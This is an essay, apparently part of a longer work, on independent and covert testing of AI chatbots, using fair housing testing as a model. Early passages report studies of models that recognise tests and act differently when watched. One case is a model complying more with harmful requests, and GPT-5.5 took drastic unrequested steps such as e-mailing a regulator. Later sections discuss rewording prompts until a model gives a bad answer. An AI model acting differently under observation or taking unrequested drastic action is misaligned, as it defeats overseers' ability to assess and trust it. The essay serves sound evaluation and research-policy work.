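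The bias can also run the other way. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that a model that detects a test may comply more readily with a harmful request, apparently because no real harm will follow. A tester would then report dangerous answers that a real user would not have received. Donnelly and colleagues report that, in a 2026 study, Knecht and colleagues added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of several open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

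Nobody therefore knows how much to correct a result for evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside organisation that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

More realistic tests can help, and they change what testers find. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by inventing a scenario and playing the other parts. They showed four tested models pairs of transcripts, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The models chose Petri's between 1% and 14% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The researchers then had the tested model criticise each of Petri's messages before it was sent, so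 that Petri could rewrite it. This raised the range to between 6% and 26%, still well below 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked worse in the more realistic tests. It had refused when the harm was explicit, but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 looked better, because much of its bad behaviour had been drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, which it took only in the more melodramatic scenarios.

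An anonymous account hides the tester from the company, but whether the test seems realistic to the model depends on what the tester types. The model might still recognize a well-known exam pasted into an anonymous account as a test. If the tester writes naturally enough, it might not detect the test even when the company knows about the account. A tester who lacks realistic material could ask former users for permission to replay their old conversations, which would also mean making up less.

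### What only permission can provide

Models' ability to recognise tests gives testers one reason to cooperate with companies. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this ability increasingly undermines evaluations that look only at models' answers, so evaluators need to examine what happens inside the model. Testers cannot get that access by using a false persona if the company keeps the model on its own computers.

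Inside access does not yet guarantee that a tester can tell when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably detected when their specially trained model had done so. But a tester with permission can use better methods as they appear. She can also ask for an older version of the model so that she can repeat an experiment, and arrange for staff to ignore an invented emergency.

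Permission also removes the fear of reprisal, which affects what researchers choose to study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, described colleagues who avoided the most sensitive subjects, or shared their findings only with people they knew, because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence came from informal conversations among people who already did such research. It therefore leaves out anyone who was put off altogether, and it comes from people who wanted the rules changed. (One of the co-authors was Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned.)

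"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several offered legal protection to people looking for conventional security flaws, but only OpenAI's protection covered academic research on model safety, and OpenAI added that after reading a draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies, and reported known suspensions during public interest research at four.

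Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules, and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. Under the technical one, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an independent review of research proposals and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers must respect other users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

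The legal promise would protect a researcher only from a lawsuit by the company, because a company cannot waive criminal law. The technical promise matters because a researcher who loses her account can't finish her study.

### Which protections exist in 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research, but not yet AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

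In January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. The statement protects good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". That is broader than the Justice Department's policy on security research, and it would plausibly cover a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. A company that adopts the statement agrees not to sue the researcher, even if she bypasses technical measures, and exempts her from terms that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues her, the company will make known that she acted in good faith.

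Adoption is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* explains that a participating company can display a banner on its HackerOne profile. A tester should look for that banner, because the well-known customers named in HackerOne's (2026) announcement, including Anthropic, had not necessarily adopted the framework.

At the time of the launch, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their programmes. OpenAI chose members of its testing network through applications and commissioned their work, in some cases for only five or ten hours a year. It also had a separate programme for safety and misuse. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic told researchers not to make a vulnerability public without notice from the company. It said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. These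 are reasonable ways to find flaws before criminals do, but a tester commissioned by the company is hardly independent of it.

Legislators have done less than HackerOne to protect researchers. In August 2026 the advocacy project disclose.io reviewed ten state bills on the most advanced AI models, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* focuses on researchers who use AI models to test other systems, and found no safe harbour for them in any of the bills. Several bills mention good faith, but none of those clauses covers independent testing. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, also had no provision for security research. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers, but companies are free to ignore it.

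European law already lets public authorities use cover identities. The non-profit Partnership on AI has asked for stronger protection for private evaluators. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for "robust safe harbor provisions" in future versions of the code, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

### Permission without an appointment

A company that adopts a safe harbour agrees in advance to be tested, but does not learn who will test its chatbot or when. A restaurant owner might agree to anonymous critics in the same way, without being able to prepare for a particular visit. The tester can therefore keep the surprise that makes a housing test informative and, when she reports her findings, truthfully tell the company that it had invited testers like her.

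Whether advance permission works depends on how the company runs the scheme. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them access codes that identify the organisation responsible. The codes would help the company tell researchers from criminals, but the company could also use them to send researchers' questions to a better model. Under the alternative they proposed, a fair appeal after a suspension, a researcher looks like any other customer until the suspension.

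Concealment could be combined with advance registration. A tester could give a university a dated list of her accounts and a plan of her study, and the university could keep both sealed until she had finished. The company would not know which accounts to favour. A swindler caught with a false account could not pass himself off as a researcher, because no university would have his account on a list. If the company suspended one of the tester's accounts during the study, she could record the suspension as a result, since a real customer might have been suspended too. She could ask for the account back later.

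The company should also make clear whether its promise covers testers who give false details. HackerOne's statement exempts researchers from restrictive terms on a limited basis and does not mention invented names or ages. Under the statement, researchers who are unsure should ask, but a tester who asks whether she may pose as a thirteen-year-old partly reveals the test. A company could avoid this by stating in advance which personas it accepts and what testers may not do, such as fake an emergency that could bring police to someone's home.

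### What a voluntary promise leaves out

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and is most likely to want to do so after an embarrassing report. HackerOne's wording protects research reported to the company "while this program is active". On a plain reading, a tester who finished her work in May and reported it in July would lose her protection if the company ended the programme in June. A court might hold the company to a promise she had relied on, but she couldn't be sure of that without suing or being sued. A better promise would cover any test that began while it was in force.

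HackerOne's statement also protects only research that someone reports to the company. Most testers should do that anyway, so that the company can fix the problem. But the research must serve mainly to make the system or its users safer, and a company could argue that a newspaper investigation served mainly to expose the company. Longpre and colleagues' version deals with this more directly: the company promises not to limit research merely because the results may go against its interests. It also covers suspended accounts, which HackerOne's statement does not mention.

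A duty to keep findings confidential can suppress the most embarrassing ones. Testers have good reason to delay publishing a security flaw, because criminals could use it. That reason is much weaker for a finding that a chatbot ranks Black applicants lower, because nobody can exploit it and job seekers would want to know about it now. If the company repairs the fault during the delay, the tester should still report how long it affected customers.

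HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, neither company's promise not to sue binds the other. The tester therefore needs permission from both, and a small deployer may never have heard of a safe harbour.

As with open studies of hiring bias, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to testing. Legislators could solve this with a statutory safe harbour for testers, which a company could not withdraw after a bad report. Without one, testers could publicly ask a company for general permission that doesn't specify a date, account or subject. If the company agreed, they could test unannounced with its consent. If it refused or did not answer, they would have a stronger case that they had no honest way to test.

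## Whether the test enforces a duty the company owes

Even a tester who can get her answer only by deception needs a reason why the company owes the public that answer. Sylvia Coleman had one in *Havens*, because the Fair Housing Act gave anyone who asked about an apartment a right not to be lied to because of race. Few AI testers can point to such a definite right. Someone who asks a landlord's chatbot about apartments comes close, since housing law applies to the answer whether a person or a program gives it. Someone who checks whether a chatbot alerts parents as advertised is testing the company's own claim, and consumer protection law may support her. Someone who tries to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent usually has no right to any particular answer.

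### A leasing assistant that refused vouchers

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman looking for an apartment in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling, wanted to use a housing choice voucher, a federal subsidy that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent. (Her case is unrelated to *Richardson v. Howard*.) An AI leasing assistant on the website of Harbor Group, which managed the building, told her that the company would not accept the voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group in nearby Evanston. The group says it then spent months investigating what the assistant told people at more than 100 Harbor properties (Open Communities, 2024). The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) reports that the investigation began in February 2023 and covered 99 properties.

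The investigators found the same refusal across several states. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* mentions more than 100 automated replies that turned away people who asked about vouchers. The group did not say in its press releases whether its investigators posed as renters. They may have needed little pretence, because anyone can ask whether a building takes vouchers.

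Human agents are often less open about such policies. The Fair Housing Justice Center's *It's Time for Housing Providers to Take Source-Of-Income Laws Seriously* (2026) describes undercover testers who contacted an estate agency in Queens in 2021. The agent replied eagerly to those who said all their income came from work. The centre had to compare how the agency treated different testers, whereas Harbor's assistant stated the policy outright.

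In September 2023 Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor, several other firms, and PERQ, the software company that supplied the assistant. The Fair Housing Act does not mention vouchers, so the plaintiffs argued that the ban had a racially discriminatory effect. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) reports that Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

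A tester who sued alone might have struggled to rely on *Havens*, because the landlord in that case lied to Coleman about vacancies, while Harbor's assistant apparently described a policy accurately and the policy itself was the alleged wrong. Richardson did not have this problem, because she wanted the apartment.

HUD's plan to withdraw its disparate impact rules has also since made the argument from racial effect less secure. A tester in Illinois could instead rely on state law, which directly bans discrimination by source of income. However, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul, Department of Human Rights Urge Illinois Appellate Court* (2026) describes a landlord's attempt to narrow that ban.

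### Whether the landlord or the software company is liable

The parties settled in January 2024, so no court decided who was liable for the assistant's answers, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing. But the consent decree gave separate duties to Harbor, the deployer, and PERQ, the vendor. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders solely because of their source of income, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities for two years. PERQ agreed not to provide any client with an assistant that illegally rejected voucher holders. PERQ's promise may protect more renters than Harbor's, since it also covers landlords nobody had tested.

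A later case involved only the vendor, Tenant Turner, which sells software that lets renters book their own apartment tours. In May 2024, three fair housing groups filed a federal complaint against it, based on tests and a review of its listings. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) explains that landlords could use the software to stop voucher holders from booking a tour. Tenant Turner replied that those renters could still contact the landlord. It removed the feature before settling in July 2026, and paid the groups $85,000 without admitting liability. The groups called the product rental technology, not AI, but the same question would arise if a landlord typed that restriction into a chatbot's instructions.

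Other cases against vendors have come from real applicants. Renters with housing vouchers brought a class action against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants. Under the settlement, reported in WRE News' *$2.3 Million Settlement in AI Screening Discrimination Lawsuit*, SafeRent can no longer recommend that a landlord accept or reject a voucher holder. A federal judge in California let a job applicant named Derek Mobley sue the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent when it screened him out. Testers would find it hard to bring cases like these, because a score or a rejection usually requires a full application with real personal details.

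These cases show that a vendor can expect to be sued but may well win. CoreLogic won because the Second Circuit found that it had not caused the denial of housing. A tester can collect evidence of who caused a denial by asking one vendor's assistant the same question at several landlords. If the assistant refuses vouchers at all of them, the vendor probably wrote the rule, while a refusal at only one is probably that landlord's own rule.

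### A test of parental alerts

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that ChatGPT turns on for users who appear to be aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts for several weeks. It said publicly in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it would also assess the new version. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect a test, but probably didn't know which accounts the testers would use.

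The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published the results in October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Most of its accounts were registered to invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a few to 19-year-olds.

To find out what would trigger a parental alert, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They used four personas. Priya, 13, asked how to cut herself more deeply, then tried again by pretending to ask about cooking knives. Amara, 14, asked for a plan to end her life. Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two personas also had hour-long ones. No conversation produced an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

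The institute received four alerts during its wider testing. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Two more came after the launch, both within an hour of the relevant tests. All four came from accounts on which testers had discussed many sensitive subjects, so the institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

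OpenAI's simpler explanation was that alerts start working only some hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before then (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours required, and others for longer. Writing for Common Sense Media in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) said that the testers also saw failures "well beyond that window".

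The institute should have published how many accounts had been linked for less than three hours and how many for longer. OpenAI's explanation does not cover silence on an account linked the day before. But it could account for much of the apparent effect of history, because accounts with long histories have usually been linked for a long time too. The institute could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a day and then repeating the conversations.

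The three-hour delay is a useful finding, however. OpenAI mentioned it on a help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. A parent who links the accounts on the evening she becomes worried about her daughter would want to know that the alerts do not work yet.

### Other protections that worked or failed

ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm, name a minimum number of calories for a girl who was starving herself, or engage in explicit sexual role play. It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT named one in 77% of its answers to those prompts before the launch and 74% after. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and on the depression prompts it fell from 63% to 3%. However,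 the share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

OpenAI replied that its own, much larger data showed an increase in hotline information shown to users under 18 over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true, because real teenagers don't ask the institute's 201 questions in the same proportions as the test does. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline.

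A poor result does not always mean a broken promise. The table compares some of OpenAI's public statements with what the testers found.

| What OpenAI said | What testers found | Did it break its word? |
|---|---|---|
| Study Hours let a parent choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode | A teenager could delete the "@study" prefix, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment | Probably not: the chats did start in that mode, and OpenAI says the exit is deliberate |
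| ChatGPT can estimate whether an adult account really belongs to a minor | In seven days it never moved an adult account to the teen version, though testers said they were 13 | Unclear: OpenAI says an estimate can take two weeks |
| Reminders "may encourage breaks" | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts | Hard to show, because of the word "may" |
| ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings | It named a favourite colour and said that it liked the user's chats | Arguably, though "should not" may describe an aim |

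Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, as ABC News notes, and from other companies it evaluates. HUD would not let a housing group with a recent financial tie to a landlord test that landlord. OpenAI's money gave the testers a reason to be lenient, but they still gave ChatGPT the worst of their five ratings, so the funding does little to discredit their criticisms. It would be a bigger problem if they had praised ChatGPT or compared it with a rival that doesn't fund them.

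### Who can sue over a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The company does not have to intend to mislead. In 2024, for example, the agency acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

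By that standard, OpenAI's omission of the three-hour delay is probably the best basis for a deception claim against it. A claim about the alerts themselves is harder to make because the help page promised them only in "limited high-risk situations", though most parents would surely think that a child's request for a suicide plan qualifies. A general promise of "stronger" protections is too vague to support much of a claim.

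Testers cannot bring that claim, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer laws, as New Mexico's did after its investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms. California also lets consumers sue over false advertising, but since 2004 they have had to show that the advertising caused them to lose money or property. A parent who paid for a subscription because of the alerts might be able to show this, but someone who opened a free account because she suspected that the alerts did not work could not.

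The District of Columbia is much more generous to testers. Its consumer law (Code of the District of Columbia, *§ 28–3905. Complaint procedures*) lets an individual sue over goods or services that she "purchased or received in order to test or evaluate" them. "Received" seems to cover a free chatbot account. The remedies include an order to stop the practice, lawyers' fees, and the greater of three times the consumer's loss or $1,500 per violation. The District's council added this right in 2012 and cited *Havens* as a model.

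The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Nides v. DVC Industries, Inc* (2025) explains what a tester has to do to use it. James Nides bought a package of pink Himalayan salt and sued the seller, alleging that the salt came from a mine in Pakistan hundreds of miles from the Himalayas. The court rejected his argument that the purchase alone made him a tester. It held that a tester must buy the product in order to test it, and must intend to do something with it, beyond reading the label, that could reveal new information. This rule would also exclude someone who only reads websites, as Laufer did. The institute's testers would easily meet it, since nobody could have learned from OpenAI's website that an hour-long conversation about suicide would produce no alert.

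An individual tester in the District probably still needs to show a concrete injury of her own, a question the court did not have to consider in Nides's case. But the court held in 2021 that public interest organisations suing on behalf of consumers do not need to show such an injury. A non-profit with a real connection to the affected consumers therefore has the clearest route to court. The institute ran its tests from the San Francisco area, so it would be wise to repeat them in Washington before suing there. OpenAI could also point out that its terms require arbitration for most disputes with users.

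Legislators can remove the uncertainty by making a company's promise a legal duty. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California measure that would require AI companies to alert parents when children show signs of self-harm. The state's attorney general would enforce it. California's existing law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect that month. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours of continuous use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

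The institute's testers saw no break reminders in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. That may not be a violation, since the sessions barely reached the time limit and a court might not treat separate chats as continuous use. OpenAI could also dispute whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. But a tester who ran a four-hour session could at least compare the result with a specific rule, without having to argue about what "may encourage breaks" means.

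### What an outsider can check about frontier AI safety

The duties help testers much less when they look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or bad dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive the user. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is probably the most relevant American law in force. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

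Checking whether these documents exist requires no deception, because anyone can visit the developer's website. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. It relied on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Questioning the model under a false name would not have settled what the framework meant.

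A covert test could be more useful if a framework described how the public version of a model behaves. Suppose a developer states that its service blocks detailed help with biological weapons, and a tester gets such help in 15 conversations out of 200. If the developer promised in its framework to block every request, she has found a breach. If it promised to reduce the risk to a level it considers acceptable, she has evidence that it may have misjudged the risk. Most frameworks are closer to this second kind. She could not tell from the test whether the developer ran the internal tests it described, told senior managers about the results or secured the model against theft.

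SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Her 15 transcripts might help to show that a statement was false, but only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so she can only hand over the evidence. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. The Act counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as such an incident, but excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. A tester who tricked a model into lying would therefore usually have no incident of this kind to report.

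New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and also leaves enforcement to officials. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks. A business that builds on such a model has a right to complain to the AI Office about a violation. This right puts the business in a better legal position than an outside researcher, but it doesn't permit the business to deceive the developer.

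### Testing without a law to enforce

Some people would reply that the danger alone justifies testing. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, it would be odd to forbid a tester to find out because no legislature had yet given her the right. The history of testing supports them. Volunteers visited property firms in Manhattan in 1953 and 1954, several years before New York City banned discrimination in most private housing. W. W. Daniel's British tests also came before the ban they helped bring about. If testers had always waited for a law, legislators would have had less evidence that one was needed.

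But severe danger is a better argument for testing than for lying. A tester usually learns just as much from a question about nerve agents if she asks it from a developer's account in her own name. A false identity matters more if a company gives fuller answers to vetted biologists, but then the severity of the risk counts against her. The vetting is a safeguard, and a successful lie may get her instructions that nobody wanted her to have. She could show that the vetting is weak by getting a false application approved and stopping before she asks anything dangerous.

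Critics of testing without a statute worry more about who decides what counts as wrongdoing. Suppose two campaigners each pose as a fifteen-year-old and ask a chatbot how to get abortion pills. One reports the chatbot as dangerous for answering, and the other for refusing. Both campaigners may be sincere, but the company can't satisfy them both.

Testers can limit their discretion by letting someone else set the standard before any results are in. The institute did this when its psychiatrists chose the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. It then required ChatGPT to provide one at least 95% of the time for the most severe harms. OpenAI had never agreed to that threshold, and a different panel might have chosen 80% or 99%, but readers can see the figure and decide whether it is reasonable.

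The worry that a tester without a statute is enforcing her own opinions is also weaker for the gravest risks, because nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help a stranger make a nerve agent. She is most likely to be enforcing her own opinions on subjects where people agree much less, such as how warmly a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager or how readily it should challenge a user's politics.

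## Whether the test shows normal behaviour or causes the failure

A housing tester asks about an advertised apartment and lets the landlord decide what to say. If he lies about vacancies, he would presumably have told a real renter the same lie. A chatbot tester can also ask an ordinary question, but she can then rephrase it fifty times until she gets a bad answer. The more rephrasing she needs, the weaker her evidence that ordinary users receive such answers.

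### Entrapment and the practical rule for testers

In American criminal law, entrapment is a defence for people whom the government talked into a crime. In federal court, the defendant has to point to evidence that government agents induced the crime, and the prosecution then has to prove that he was already willing to commit it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer got to know Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informer repeatedly asked him for drugs, saying that he was suffering because his treatment was not working. Sherman eventually gave in and bought him some. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Sherman's conviction. If Sherman had readily agreed the first time, the defence would probably have failed, because merely giving someone an opportunity to break the law is not entrapment.

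Landlords can seldom use the entrapment defence. It applies to criminal charges, and most fair housing cases are civil. It also concerns the government's conduct, but many testers work for private groups. Even if a court applied the same principle to a private tester, the defence would probably fail, because she gives the landlord only the same opportunity as any other caller.

The idea behind the defence still affects how much a test proves, so testers must not press for a discriminatory answer. HUD's ban on volunteering extra preferences helps prevent this. A tester who tells an agent how glad she is to see no children in the building may get a discriminatory remark in reply, but the agent may only be trying to please a customer. The remark could still break the law, since the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory statements as well as refusals, but it is poor evidence of how the agent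 treats a family that asks about an apartment.

Some states, including California, define entrapment by whether the police behaved in a way that would have tempted a normally law-abiding person, regardless of what the defendant was like. This definition is easier to apply to chatbots because anyone can read the tester's messages and judge whether an ordinary user might have sent them. It is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to be willing to give a bad answer before the tester arrived.

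### One question or a thousand

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one question an average of once in 1,000 times. A tester who asks once will almost certainly get a safe answer. If she asks 1,000 times, she has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and if she asks 5,000 times, the chance is over 99%. If she then publishes only the dangerous answer, readers cannot tell this chatbot from one that gives such answers half the time.

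A rare failure can still matter. If a question gets a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 times and a million people ask it in a year, about 1,000 of them will get that answer. A tester who repeats an ordinary question has not caused the failure, and if she reports how many times she asked, she has measured how common it is.

A tester who rewords the question after each refusal is measuring what a determined user can get. That is worth knowing. One of the invented teenagers in the test of ChatGPT for Teens disguised her question and tried again, and a real child might well do the same. But the response to a prompt that took a specialist three weeks to write is weak evidence of what children would get. A tester should decide in advance which kind of user to imitate and stop where that user would probably stop.

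### The prompts behind the New York Times lawsuit

The best-known dispute about this began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 pages of examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. In its motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), the company said that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and exploited a bug, and that the prompts were deceptive and broke its terms of use. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

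The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI’s motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024)). The newspaper argued that OpenAI was really objecting to what the investigation had exposed (Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024)).

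Both sides could be right about what happened, since a person can type the openings of articles tens of thousands of times. Whether the test was fair depends on what the Times wanted to prove. Persistent prompting was a reasonable way to find out whether the model had stored its articles, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce several paragraphs by chance if they weren't in the prompt. But tens of thousands of attempts by someone the Times had hired would be weak evidence that ChatGPT regularly gives readers its articles for free.

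### What the court has decided since

Judge Sidney Stein let most of the case continue in April 2025. The Times claimed, among other things, that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copyright infringement by their users, so it had to show that users were infringing. The companies relied on a 1998 case in which the legal publisher West had accused a CD-ROM maker of helping customers copy the arrangement of its law reports. West could identify only one person who had copied the arrangement, its own lawyer, and West lost.

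Stein explained that West had lost at a later stage, when a court looks at the evidence (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025)). The Times only had to make its claim plausible, and it did so with Exhibit J together with "widely publicized" reports of users obtaining copyrighted text. A judge in a similar lawsuit against the AI company Cohere agreed that publishers could begin with their own investigator's prompts (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025)).

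A tester's prompts can therefore help to get a case started. Stein never had to decide whether they could win it, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* ruled out this theory of liability and the Times dropped the claim. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Stein dismissed the claim for good in August 2026.

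The two sides now also argue over real users' conversations. OpenAI says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of text from the publishers' articles, or 1.2 per million. It says that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates.

The same brief suggests how much more repeated prompting can recover. OpenAI's expert used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, with models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

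These are one party's figures, and the publishers have accused OpenAI of withholding evidence. They want the court to rule on that accusation before it considers what ChatGPT's answers copied, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The dates of the conversations also matter, because a low rate of copying after OpenAI installed a filter to block it would not show that the rate had been low before. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs from before the filter was installed (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

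OpenAI also asked that month for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports. This is the most reasonable part of its complaint, because the number of attempts would show how hard it was to make the system copy articles. Getting 100 copied articles would have been easy if it took 200 attempts, but hard if it took 50,000.

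In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side could win without a trial (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the newspaper of manipulating its prompts to force the copying. Stein's rulings so far have not settled whether it did. Longpre and colleagues cite the hacking accusation as a sign that independent testers of AI face a real legal risk.

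### Differences between testers that nobody recorded

A tester can also affect the result without pressing for anything. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman examined the Urban Institute's paired tests of employers and argued that matched testers may still differ in ways the organisers did not record, such as confidence or charm. Matching may even make those differences matter more, because an employer who sees two people with the same qualifications has to choose on some other basis and may pick the one who seemed more relaxed.

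Heckman and Siegelman also worried about testers' expectations. The organisers had told the testers the study's purpose, so a Black tester who expected a rejection might have been more guarded in the interview and done worse because of it. HUD tries to limit such effects by training its testers to follow a standard script, but their tone of voice can still vary.

These problems disappear when software sends a chatbot the same text twice and changes only the name, because the tone is equally confident both times and there is no human tester to be nervous about the outcome.

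The name may still suggest something besides race. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) tested AI housing recommendations with names from a well-known list and warned that its Black-sounding and white-sounding names also suggest different social classes. A gap in recommendations between the two sets of names could therefore partly reflect class.

Heckman and Siegelman also pointed out that, even when the text is identical, the level of qualification the researcher chooses can determine which applicant an employer prefers. Suppose an employer wants people who would score above 70 on some measure of ability. Two CVs both suggest a score of about 60, but the employer believes that ability varies more in the first applicant's group, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5. It will then estimate a 16% chance that the first applicant is good enough and a 2% chance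 that the second is, so it may call only the first. If the researcher had sent CVs that suggested a score of 80, the chances would have been 84% and 98%, and the same employer would have preferred the second applicant.

Screening software that has learned from past hiring decisions could behave the same way. That would still be discrimination, but the size of the gap, and even its direction, may depend on how good the researcher made the CVs. She should test several levels of quality before making a general claim about the employer.

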